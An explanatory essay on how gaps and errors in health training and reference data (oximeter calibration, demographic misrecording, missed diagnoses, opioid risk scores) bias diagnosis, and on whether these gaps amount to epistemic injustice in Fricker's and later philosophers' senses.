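# Epistemic justice in health data: who is missing from training and reference data, and what that does to diagnosis

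## How a body becomes health data

Diagnosis relies on comparing a patient's body with other bodies. A laboratory compares a blood result with the results of healthy volunteers, a manufacturer tunes a sensor on a group of test subjects, and an AI model learns what a disease looks like from the files of past patients. If those people had lighter skin than the patient, were younger, or lived nearer to a good hospital, the comparison may mislead and a doctor may miss an illness. Some philosophers also see an epistemic injustice here, which Miranda Fricker defined as a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The gaps in the data arise in quite different ways, and judging that claim takes some knowledge of them.

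### One patient, from symptom to diagnosis

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and has felt tired for months. Her tiredness becomes data only after she decides it deserves a doctor's time, gets an appointment and describes it, and the doctor summarises her description in a few typed words. The doctor suspects anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), and sends a blood sample to the laboratory. A nurse clips a sensor called a pulse oximeter to Ruth's finger to estimate the oxygen in her blood by shining light through the skin.

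Devices like the pulse oximeter measure something convenient and convert it into the quantity doctors want. The oximeter detects how much light gets through a fingertip, and a formula turns that into an oxygen level. Engineers fitted the formula to reference data, which are measurements from a chosen group of people. Reference data also determine what counts as normal. For many blood tests, a laboratory tests a sample of healthy people and takes the middle 95% of their results as the reference interval. The interval describes whoever was in the sample, and by construction one healthy person in twenty falls outside it.

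A threshold is a cut-off at which someone acts. For anaemia, the World Health Organization sets it at 12 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood for women and 13 for men. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) applied these values to British records in *The Label Is Not the Disease*. Ruth's result of 11.6 is below the threshold for women. At 12.5 she would not have been classed as anaemic, but a man would.

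The number goes into Ruth's electronic health record beside her age, sex, ethnicity and prescriptions. If the doctor makes the diagnosis, the record also gets a standard diagnosis code. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) points out that these codes exist mainly for billing, not research. Many records together make a dataset, and a registry is a dataset about people who share something, such as a disease. One of the largest pools of records is Epic Cosmos, run by the American records company Epic. *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, a study that used Cosmos, reports that it covers 304 million patients from more than 2,133 hospitals, and that each site translates its local entries into a shared vocabulary before sending them.

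Developers train a model on such a dataset. Each training example pairs inputs, such as Ruth's age and blood results, with a label that gives the answer for her case, here "anaemia" or "no anaemia". A computer adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then produces a score for each new patient, and the software alerts the doctor if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. The doctor agrees or disagrees and may record a diagnosis, which can become a label in the next dataset. All of this, from the oximeter to the model, is health data infrastructure.

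### Four failures that share one name

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argued that "biased data", a common explanation when such a system serves some patients badly, is too broad a term to be useful. In their example, an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose model underrates female job candidates also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because the labels are human ratings, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. Later writers have not agreed on names for these problems; *Bias by Design?* (2025) found categories that overlap and differ between sources. For following Ruth's path, distinguishing four failures is enough.

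If Ruth had stayed at home, no dataset would contain her. Cosmos holds only care that clinicians document in Epic's software, so people who have little contact with health systems can be under-represented, as *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* acknowledges. Some have reason to stay away. Chen and colleagues report that autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. Coverage also varies by region. *State of abdominal CT datasets* reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal scans and found that about three quarters were in North America and Europe and none were in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. Even with perfect sampling, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only about 5% of the sample, and Suresh and Guttag note that a model may learn that group's pattern less well.

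Other people are in the data, but their measurements are wrong. Pulse oximeters are the standard example, since their accuracy varies with characteristics of the skin, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* explains. Poor image quality can cause similar errors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes software that looks for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. In validation its sensitivity, the share of ill people it caught, was 87%. In public clinics in northern India its sensitivity was 60–80%, partly because the cameras there took poorer pictures, so its false negative rate, the share of ill people it missed, rose from 13% to 20–40%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, fell as low as 14%.

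Health data can also include accurate measurements of a person but list that person under a demographic category that does not fit. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million American primary-care patients to their census answers. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the medical records and differed from the census in another 8.0%. Only 0.5% of the 127,160 people listed as multiracial in either source were listed that way in both. The most likely cause is the clinics' forms, since 86% of patients with several races in the census and one in the clinic came from large practices that had no multiracial patients on file. People preparing datasets also sometimes delete patients who fit neither of two gender categories, as Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tackling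 algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*.

Nobody can check how a diagnostic tool performs in a subgroup of patients unless the records identify its members. Misidentifying patients can also distort what doctors believe about who gets ill. Ouyang and colleagues found type 2 diabetes in 13.7% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and 12.4% of white patients when they sorted people by the race in their medical records. When they sorted people by census answers, the figures were 17.0% and 11.5%, so the gap grew from about one percentage point to more than five. Census answers are not fully reliable either, since 5.1% of people gave non-matching answers in two Census Bureau surveys a few years apart.

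The remaining failure is a wrong label. If Ruth's doctor had attributed her tiredness to age, her record would show no anaemia, and a model trained on it would learn that people with inputs like hers are healthy. Jeong and colleagues could measure how often similar errors occur because UK Biobank, a British research project, tested its volunteers' blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among 186,449 volunteers, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Five years later, doctors had recorded anaemia in only 31% of the people whose anaemia had been missed.

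The researchers then trained one set of models on the recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, and compared how well they picked out undiagnosed people for testing. When the highest-scoring 10% were tested, the models trained on records found 23–29% fewer cases. For diabetes, the whole difference was among non-white participants. In that group, the model trained on records found 32% of the undiagnosed cases and the model trained on blood results found 89%, though the latter selected three quarters of the group for testing.

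This may not all be neglect. A doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. The blood test for diabetes may give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar. And doctors had recognised anaemia more often in non-white participants and in the most deprived, contrary to what many would expect.

The bias can enter earlier, in the decision to test, because developers commonly treat an untested patient as a healthy one. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and white emergency patients at two American hospitals on age, sex, complaint and urgency. In Boston, 61.3% of Black patients and 63.0% of white patients had a full blood count, and 9.5% and 10.3% had a blood culture, which detects infection. Black patients were more likely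 to be tested for troponin, a marker of heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). These differences are small, and the study could not establish why they arose, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of visits will learn them. Developers run a similar risk when they train on a proxy, or substitute measure, such as the cost of care in place of the need for care.

### One threshold, two groups

A test can fail a group and still look excellent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blood marker rises in people with some disease. In group A, healthy people average 6 and sick people average 10. In group B, both averages are two points lower, 4 for healthy people and 8 for sick people. Values around each average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about 95% of people lie within two points of their average. The laboratory set its threshold using group A and flags anyone above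 8.

A cutoff of 8 is two standard deviations below the average for sick people in A, so the test catches about 97.7% of them, but 8 is the average for sick people in B, so it catches only 50% of them. If 5% of all sick people belong to B, overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 97.7% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 95%. A hospital that sees only this figure would buy the test, and half of the sick people in B would go home untreated.

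The marker works in group B. Sick and healthy people are four points apart in both groups, and a threshold of 6 would work as well for B as 8 does for A.

| Threshold | Sick people caught, A | Sick people caught, B | False alarms among healthy, A | False alarms among healthy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for everyone | 98% | 50% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 7 for everyone | 99.9% | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 6 for everyone | over 99.9% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
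| 8 for A, 6 for B | 98% | 98% | 2% | 2% |

In this example, the records can also hide the cases the test misses. If the hospital has no other way of detecting the disease, it will record a diagnosis only when the marker is above 8. Anyone who then checks the test against the records will find a sensitivity of 100% in both groups, because the sick people the test missed are recorded as healthy.

### When more data helps

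If the threshold stays at 8, recruiting more people from B only makes the estimate of the 50% more precise. Suppose instead that a computer picks the single threshold with the fewest total errors, and that half the people in each group are sick. With 95% of the data from A, it will pick about 7.9. With equal numbers from A and B, it will pick 7, which catches 84% of the sick in B but gives 16% of the healthy people in A a false alarm. To reduce errors in one group without adding them in the other, developers must either let the tool treat B differently or give it the information that explains the shift. For example, if the marker runs low in people who take a certain drug, and most of B takes it, a tool with data on who takes the drug can correct for it without data on who belongs to B.

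Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put this into a formula. The gap in error between two groups is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

V is variance, the error from learning from a limited sample, and data from more patients will shrink it. B is statistical bias, the error of a model too rigid to fit the group. N is noise, the error that even the best possible model would make with the variables it has, and only new variables can reduce it. In the invented example, the gap is all B because one threshold cannot fit both groups. The formula assumes the labels are correct, so wrong labels are a separate problem.

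A model can sometimes treat groups differently without being told who belongs to which group, because it can infer this from the inputs. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained models to predict patients' sex, age, race or skin type from medical images, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sex, the models scored up to 0.986 on chest X-rays but only 0.642 on photographs of the retina.

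A model's ability to tell groups apart can also do harm. When the researchers relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy, models trained on images that hid the group performed about as well as before, with no significant loss, because the other group's correct labels outweighed the wrong ones. When the group was easy to see, the models got worse for the mislabelled group in particular. In the invented example, B needs the model to treat it differently, but this harms B when its labels are bad.

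Experiments on real patients' data confirm that extra data from a subgroup helps in some cases more than in others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the training set the same size and varied one subgroup's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on any from there. They propose that balance matters when the model's internal representation separates the groups, but their evidence that this is the cause is only preliminary.

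Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the remedy most hospitals would try, which is to add patients from other hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one American hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every such addition raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but lowered it for patients in the category "Other". Across the hospitals, raising a subgroup's share of the data did not reliably change accuracy for that subgroup. The best results came from combining added data with recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training so that, for example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome.

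## Why a gap in the data may wrong people as knowers

A test that misses half the sick people in one group clearly harms that group. The claim that it also wrongs them as knowers is less obvious, because it comes from a theory about conversations, in which one person speaks and another decides whether to believe them. Calculating a laboratory reference interval involves no such conversation.

### Disbelief and missing concepts

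Listeners have to judge quickly how far to trust a speaker, and they use stereotypes to do it. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, accepts that this is often harmless. But if the stereotype contains a prejudice, the listener may give the speaker less credibility than she deserves, which Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He misses the truth about his son, and he also wrongs Marge by failing to respect her ability to know things.

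Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice. She imagines a philosopher who looks a man up online, takes him for a medic and discounts his opinion on ethics, when he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. The man gets less credibility than he deserves, but Fricker calls this an innocent error, and she would not call it testimonial injustice even if the search had been hopelessly careless. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, also excludes deliberate manipulation, since someone who knows the speaker is right has not misjudged her. These limits matter for health data because many of its gaps come from carelessness rather than contempt.

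Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, affects people who cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it, because the shared concept does not exist yet. Her central example is Carmita Wood, whom a professor harassed while she worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. Nobody had a name for what he had done, so she struggled to explain it to an official. Women planning a public meeting about such behaviour came up with the term "sexual harassment". *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization* lists Fricker's conditions: the person has an interest in being understood, a gap in shared concepts prevents this, the gap exists because society has shut some group out of making those concepts, and the person belongs to that group. The paper disputes only the last condition. Some gaps in understanding are bad luck rather than injustice, and *Speak No Evil* gives the example of patients with undiagnosed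 illnesses.

Black feminist writers had described much of this before Fricker named it. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins argued that stereotypes of Black women helped discredit what they knew, and that institutions run by white men decided what counted as knowledge. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 how people who belong to two groups can be overlooked when each group is considered separately. In one of her examples, a court rejected a discrimination claim by Black women against General Motors partly because the company had hired women, though those women were white. Statistics that report results for women and for ethnic minorities, but not for women from ethnic minorities, hide these women in the same way.

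The philosopher Kristie Dotson later drew on both writers to describe two kinds of silencing. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) defines them. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as a knower. In testimonial smothering, the speaker holds back because they expect a hostile reception. If a patient holds back a symptom for this reason, it will be missing from the record.

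### Illness as a reason for doubt

In *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Carel and Kidd (2014) argue that people often treat the ill as confused, emotional or unreliable simply because they are ill. Carel once watched a doctor stitch a woman who had just given birth. When the woman said it hurt and asked whether he was using anaesthetic, he replied that there was no need because he was nearly finished. Elyn Saks, who has a psychiatric history, went to an emergency room with a brain haemorrhage. The staff sent her home after learning of that history, although her companion insisted that this was nothing like her psychotic episodes.

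Disbelief can also keep a fact out of medicine. In the 1940s, surgeons used curare as an anaesthetic, although it paralyses people without dulling pain. Patients, many of them small children, complained afterwards that they had felt everything. Doctors did not believe them until a colleague took the drug and confirmed what they had said.

These anecdotes show that such disbelief happens, but not how common it is. Carel and Kidd's own comparison also complicates the idea that illness itself lowers credibility. Many doctors doubt people with chronic fatigue syndrome, whose test results often come back normal. Yet doctors usually believe people with Munchausen syndrome, who fake symptoms, until the medical facts contradict them. This suggests that doctors doubt patients at least partly because medicine cannot confirm their complaints. If so, a gap in medical knowledge can make doctors less likely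 to believe a patient.

The Polyphony's *Whose Body is it Anyway* (2025) quotes the writer Maya Dusenbery on the same circle, in which doctors dismiss women's symptoms because medical knowledge of women's bodies is more limited, and these dismissals keep that knowledge limited.

### Missing concepts or missing facts

Opioid risk scores can lead a doctor to doubt a patient's report of pain, and this is fairly close to the kind of case Fricker's account describes. It is harder to say what kind of wrong, if any, occurs when researchers never collected the data.

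Heart attacks are the best case for calling a gap in the data hermeneutical injustice. Newey and Rennick (2025), in *Epistemic Deprivation*, write that women's heart attacks can feel quite different from men's, and that doctors often call the symptoms "atypical". Before doctors recognised the difference, a woman might know exactly what she felt but not that it was a heart attack, and her doctor might not know either. Newey and Rennick count this as a gap in the shared concept of a heart attack. The gap seems to meet Fricker's conditions, provided it arose because medicine had neglected women.

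Even here, it is unclear whether a concept was missing. Suppose the woman feels sick and her jaw hurts. She and her doctor have the concepts of nausea, pain and a heart attack, but they do not know that the three can occur together. The problem is conceptual only if both of them understand "heart attack" to mean a man clutching his chest. The practice of calling women's symptoms "atypical" suggests that they do, because it takes men's symptoms as the norm.

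Newey and Rennick argue that in many other cases the concepts are all there and only the facts are missing. They call this wrong epistemic deprivation. It occurs when a person or group lacks knowledge, or the means to get it, and two conditions hold:

1. the knowledge is valuable;
2. they lack it for no good reason.

They use "knowledge" to mean just true belief, and their clearest examples of valuable knowledge are facts people need to protect their health and safety.

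The heartburn drug ranitidine, once sold as Zantac, is one test case. A company that makes a generic drug, a cheaper copy with the same active ingredient, does not have to repeat the full trials. It gives the copy to healthy volunteers and checks that they absorb it much as they absorb the original. European rules require at least 12 volunteers and allow absorption between 80% and 125% of the original's. The volunteers are usually young men. In such studies, a filler called polyethylene glycol raised the absorption of ranitidine by 63%, so researchers concluded that a generic could contain less of the drug. Later work found that the filler lowers absorption in women by 24%. If men and women absorb the original equally well, a woman gets about 47% (0.76 ÷ 1.63) of what a man gets from the same pill with the filler.

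These figures come from *Sex Matters*, a book by the physician Alyson McGregor, who concluded that the generic was about half as effective in women. That goes too far, since halving the amount absorbed need not halve the relief from heartburn. Still, a woman choosing a pill would want to know how much of the drug she is likely to absorb. The reasons for not finding out also look weak. Adding a dozen women to a study of this size costs little. European guidance tells companies to consider the possible risk to a pregnancy, but that is a poor excuse for leaving women out when they already take the branded drug.

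The patient cannot solve the problem by trying harder. A woman who searches the trial databases and finds that the studies left women out can stop believing that the generic is right for her, but she still cannot find out whether it is. A man who reads only the leaflet can be better informed than she is after an evening's research.

Metal-on-metal hip replacements are a less clear case. Surgeons once favoured them for younger patients because the makers expected them to last, but they failed more often in women, causing pain, inflammation and raised levels of metal in the blood. Newey and Rennick follow the philosopher Katrina Hutchison, who argues that the makers ignored differences in how people walk, sit, stand and have sex. Their failure rates come from a review of hip resurfacing, a related operation. The higher rate in women also does not show that movement was the cause. Women tend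 to receive smaller implants, which may explain part of the difference.

The cause matters less to the patient, who needs to know her risk regardless, but it does affect the second condition. Nobody could have known the failure rate in women before women had the implants, so the makers are at fault only if they had reason to expect a difference and did not test for it. Once surgeons had seen the failures, anyone who still quoted a single risk for both sexes had a much weaker excuse.

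Newey and Rennick also describe cases that meet only one condition, or neither.

| Case | Is the knowledge valuable? | Is there a good reason for the gap? | Epistemic deprivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests a generic drug only on men | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody yet understands how to discover a useful fact | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trial is too dangerous for pregnant women | Yes | Yes | No |
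| A prejudiced researcher leaves women out of a study of Beethoven and hair growth | No | No | No |
| Researchers test a prostate cancer drug only on people with prostates | Not for anyone else | Yes | No |

The reasons given for a gap in the data need checking in each case. Pregnancy may justify leaving a pregnant woman out of a trial, but researchers have used it to exclude all women of childbearing age. And if nobody knows how to fill a gap, that may be only because funders never paid anyone to try.

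A gap of this kind can also lead doctors to disbelieve patients. Suppose Ruth takes generic ranitidine and tells her doctor that it works less well than the branded drug. The doctor replies that studies have shown the two to be equivalent. McGregor reports that doctors often dismiss women in this way. If the doctor would have said the same to a man, the dismissal is an innocent error by Fricker's definition, yet Ruth is right and the doctor has discounted what she knows. Looking for prejudice in the doctor would not reveal this problem.

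### Knowledge that exists but does not arrive

Before Newey and Rennick, the philosopher David Coady had argued that epistemic injustice can be distributive, as when someone gets less than a fair share of knowledge. Fricker had resisted treating credibility this way. People must decide how to share wealth because it is scarce, she argued, but believing one speaker doesn't leave less belief for another, and a listener need only go by the evidence. In 2017, she accepted Coady's point for goods such as education and expert advice, and suggested calling her own two forms of epistemic injustice discriminatory. She added that the categories overlap, since discrimination is often why someone gets less than their share.

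Her contrast between wealth and credibility is weaker where attention is limited. Quaresmini and colleagues point out that when software ranks speakers, giving some speakers undeserved credibility can directly reduce how much others get. A doctor with ten minutes per patient faces a similar constraint.

Cervical screening is an example of unjust distribution of information. Project EPIC's *The Epistemic Determinants of Health* (2025) cites a survey by the Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, in which 56% of people did not know they could stop the test at any point and 77% did not know they could ask for a smaller speculum. The health service's simplified guide for people with learning disabilities did not mention the speculum either. This information already exists and only has to be passed on, whereas nobody knew the facts about ranitidine and women until someone ran the study.

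People can also be epistemically deprived even when no one else is better informed. In one of Newey and Rennick's examples, a government funds research on prostate cancer but not on ovarian cancer, for no good reason. Everyone is then equally ignorant about ovarian cancer, but the ignorance deprives only people with ovaries.

### Objections

Philosophers have proposed many forms of epistemic injustice since 2007. Quaresmini and colleagues define twelve, and a term that covers every way of being kept ignorant may stop being useful. Fricker wants to keep the discriminatory forms narrow and give other wrongs their own names. Newey and Rennick answer that deprivation needs neither a speaker nor a missing concept. They accept that later theory may classify it as hermeneutical injustice, but would still separate the two in practice because the remedies differ. This is a good reason for a separate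 name, but to show that the ignorance wrongs people as knowers, they need their other argument, that people cannot run their own lives without true beliefs about their bodies.

Ordinary distributive injustice covers part of the wrong, since women got the worse implants and bore the pain, but a gap in the data can also wrong a woman who is never physically harmed. Imagine two women who receive the same metal hip after hearing the same risk figure, which came from men. One implant fails and the other lasts for decades. Only the first woman suffers physically, but both made the decision using a number that was wrong for them. The second woman's complaint is real, though clearly smaller than the first's. The rules on informed consent do not fully solve this, because a doctor can share everything anyone knows and the patient will still lack the fact she needs. Braun and Hummel (2022), in *Data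 justice and data solidarity*, add that a distribution can look fair and still be unjust if it fails to recognise people or leaves them powerless.

Some gaps do have good reasons, most often cost. If a side effect affects 1 in 100 people in some subgroup, researchers would need about 300 people from it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the subgroup is 1% of patients, a trial of 3,000 that recruits in proportion will include 30 of them and have a 26% chance of seeing a case. Recruiting 300 in proportion would take a trial of 30,000. Deliberately recruiting more people from the subgroup is cheaper, but researchers cannot do that for every subgroup at once. Newey and Rennick leave open how much cost amounts to a good reason. People who accept their definition can therefore agree on easy cases, such as the dozen women missing from a generic drug study, and still disagree about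 most real gaps, such as having too few people from a rare subgroup in a large trial.

Privacy can also be a good reason for a gap in the data. Braun and Hummel discuss the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when, according to one critic, people were quicker to call for sharing mobile phone data than they would have been in rich countries. Being visible in data can harm a group, so its members may prefer to stay out. But it matters whose reason it is. Hispanic families in California had good reason to avoid hospitals that checked citizenship, but that does not mean there was a good reason for the checks.

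Often no particular person has done anything wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes wrongs between individuals from wrongs that institutions produce, as Christman (2012) summarises in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*. In one of Anderson's examples, which Fricker retells, a court keeps calling the same old white men as expert witnesses because nobody has updated its list for years. The court never asks the other experts, though nobody intends to silence them.

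A laboratory that still uses a reference interval based on a narrow group of volunteers resembles that court. Anderson argues that individual virtue will not help much, because each person may be behaving innocently, so the rules have to change. Fricker accepts that testimonial injustice can be structural in this way, but warns that an unintended wrong can still be someone's fault. The regulator who sets the rules for generic drugs may be blameless until someone reports the results in women, but has less of an excuse afterwards.

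Christman cautions that institutional rules need the support of the people who live under them, and he thinks resentment has weakened affirmative action in the United States. He also doubts that anyone can always tell in advance which unheard complaints are genuine. Before a concept for the complaint exists, a listener may not know whether the speaker is describing a real harm or asking for special treatment. This is a much smaller problem for missing facts than for the hermeneutical reading, because researchers can measure how women absorb ranitidine whether or not anyone believed the women beforehand.

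### What would put it right

If the wrong is prejudiced disbelief, listeners have to change. Fricker recommends that they learn to notice prejudice and correct for it, and Carel and Kidd would have doctors ask whether a patient seems unclear because the doctors have not learned to understand her. Newey and Rennick show that this does little about missing facts. Their example is a doctor who disbelieves women's reports of side effects and also prescribes generics to everyone, sincerely telling patients that the drugs work equally well. Overcoming the prejudice would make the doctor listen to the women more fairly, but it would not improve the information about the drugs.

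If concepts are missing, patients need to help create them. Carel and Kidd propose philosophical ideas that patients can use to describe how illness has changed their lives. They also praise Kingston General Hospital in Ontario, where patients sit on key committees and staff who decide something without consulting patients must explain why. A heart attack clinic run this way might have learned sooner what women were feeling, but it would still have needed to count cases to find out how often those feelings meant a heart attack.

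When knowledge is unfairly distributed, the remedy is to share existing knowledge more effectively, for example through leaflets that mention the smaller speculum. This is probably the cheapest remedy.

Remedying epistemic deprivation requires new data. Newey and Rennick want companies to test drugs and devices on women and gender minorities and to publish the results separately. Until then, they want doctors to tell patients where evidence is missing, and to recommend the branded drug when there is too little evidence for a generic. Telling patients about a gap can only protect them from a false belief, but doctors can do it immediately, while new trials take years.

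Pot (2022), in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, discusses patients sharing their medical records for research as a possible act of solidarity, which she defines as accepting a burden to help people in a similar position. When a group is missing from the data, filling the gap this way puts part of the burden on the people the gap has already harmed. Newey and Rennick see the same problem in asking patients to report side effects and question their doctors, and they conclude that only top-down changes, such as new testing rules, can lift that burden.

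## When a clinical score overrides the patient

A gap in the data can lead a doctor to disbelieve a patient, as when Ruth complained about her generic ranitidine. Plentiful data can have the same effect. American doctors and pharmacists who prescribe or dispense opioid painkillers often see a risk score beside the patient's name. Philosophers who argue about epistemic injustice and medical software often discuss this example.

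### From prescriptions to a three-digit number

American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each person. NarxCare is the dominant software for reading them. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) puts its reach at more than 20 states, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* puts it at 52 of the country's 54 programs.

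According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), the maker's manual, the software computes two kinds of score. The Narx Scores, one each for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, run from 000 to 999 and describe how much of a drug someone has received. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions. For the first two digits, the software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the past 60 days to the past two years. It converts each count to a scale from 0 to 99, which roughly gives the patient's rank among everyone in the state's database, and averages the four periods. Then it takes a weighted average. The manual works through a patient with 15 prescribers and 6 pharmacies in a year:

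| Factor | Average on the 0–99 scale | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63, the first two digits of the score. The last digit is 2, for the patient's two active opioid prescriptions, so the score is 632. Only about 1% of people score 600 or more.

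The Overdose Risk Score is meant to predict accidental death from an overdose. The company trained it on more than 5,000 people who had died this way in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, and on 500,000 patients who had not. All nine inputs come from the dispensing database. The total opioid dose over the past year counts most, at 25–30% of the score's weight. This total includes drugs such as buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction, so a patient who enters treatment can get a higher score. The database doesn't contain past overdoses, mental illness or lung disease, which all affect the risk of dying.

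Many hospitals display Narx Scores beside the patient's vital signs, and the company encourages clinicians to look at them early in the visit. The manual warns repeatedly that no score should be the "sole justification for providing or refusing to provide medications", and notes that a patient may have seen 17 prescribers in a year because a clinic rotates its staff. However, *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the company's guidance was contradictory. Its marketing presented the overdose score as a way to raise awareness, while its user guides recommended specific actions for each range of scores. Doctors also have reasons to be cautious about prescribing. Many states encourage or require them to check the database, and the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has warned that doctors could lose their licences if the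 authorities label them overprescribers.

### Pozzi's argument

Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, bases her argument on the case of a patient called Kathryn, whose story appeared in *Wired*. Kathryn had severe abdominal pain from endometriosis, which opioids mostly controlled. She went to hospital in pain, and a few days later the staff sent her home, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist then ended their relationship. Kathryn later learned that she had a high opioid risk score, apparently because she collected strong medicines for her sick pets. She could not get the record cleared.

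The argument has three premises:

1. The score has an authority it has not earned. It settles who counts as high-risk, and neither the doctor nor the patient can correct it.
2. This authority prevents doctors and patients from understanding the situation and talking about it.
3. The disadvantage falls mainly on people who already have little say, such as people with addictions and members of minorities.

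Pozzi concludes that if all three are true, the patient suffers hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's term for the wrong done to people when shared concepts are inadequate for understanding their experiences.

To support the first premise, Pozzi compares the score with a doctor reading a CT scan. Patients defer to the doctor too, but the doctor has earned that deference through training and experience. Medicine also has its own definition of addiction, but the company chose which prescription patterns to count and how heavily to weight them. She argues that a red flag comes to stand for addiction whether or not the patient meets the medical definition. Following Oliva, she adds that officials judge the system a success if prescriptions fall, without asking whether patients are in more pain.

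She supports the second premise with interviews with clinicians. One kept the database secret from patients as far as possible and called it "a cat and mouse thing". Another would leave the room to check the record, then might come back and tell the patient that they had not been honest. Patients who don't know about the score cannot dispute it, and those who do must argue with a doctor who already believes it, to whom a truthful denial sounds like a lie.

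Pozzi calls this process automated hermeneutical appropriation, meaning that software settles meanings that doctors and patients should work out together, and nobody involved can overrule it. She thinks this defeats Fricker's usual remedy, which is for the listener to notice prejudice and correct for it. Kathryn's doctor might listen carefully and still be unable to see why the score was high, or to prescribe without risking her own career. Pozzi therefore counts doctors among the people wronged.

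Some of this is now out of date. Pozzi wrote eight months before the manual came out and took her list of inputs from Oliva. The list included distance travelled, method of payment, criminal history and a history of sexual abuse, and she argued that counting sexual abuse would give women higher scores. The manual's nine inputs include none of these four, but they do include the number of prescribers, so people with complicated illnesses who see many specialists may still look suspicious. The calculation is also less mysterious than she supposed, although the company gives only rough weights for the overdose score.

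It is also unclear whether the score replaces the meaning of "addiction". Officially, a Narx Score measures exposure and the overdose score estimates a risk of death. A doctor who reads 632 as "addict" is drawing their own conclusion, though a single number makes that easy. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a review of such tools, warns of clinicians who stop reviewing the data and react to a label. Kathryn also had the concepts she needed. She knew what had raised her score and needed a doctor who would act on that knowledge. Her case looks closer to testimonial injustice, but Fricker's version requires prejudice.

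### Categories that stop changing

*Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) uses Dotson's concept of contributory injustice. This occurs when a marginalised group has developed its own way of understanding an experience, but people with more power ignore it and keep using a prejudiced one. Patients whose COVID-19 symptoms lasted for months documented them and wrote a report defining "Long COVID", while many doctors assumed the illness could not last that long.

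Hardalupas argues that AI makes this more likely through epistemic calcification, in which an institution builds one way of seeing a problem so deeply into its systems that it stays dominant without adapting. The process starts when developers choose the labels. If they train a skin disease tool on photographs, they build in the assumption that photographs are enough for a diagnosis, and leave out how the skin feels to the patient. Companies then sell the same tool to very different clinics. Staff tend to defer to it, and hospitals are slow to replace old software.

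An American algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients it selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers of software for diagnosing autism relied on research that describes autistic people as socially abnormal and gives more weight to carers and professionals than to autistic people themselves.

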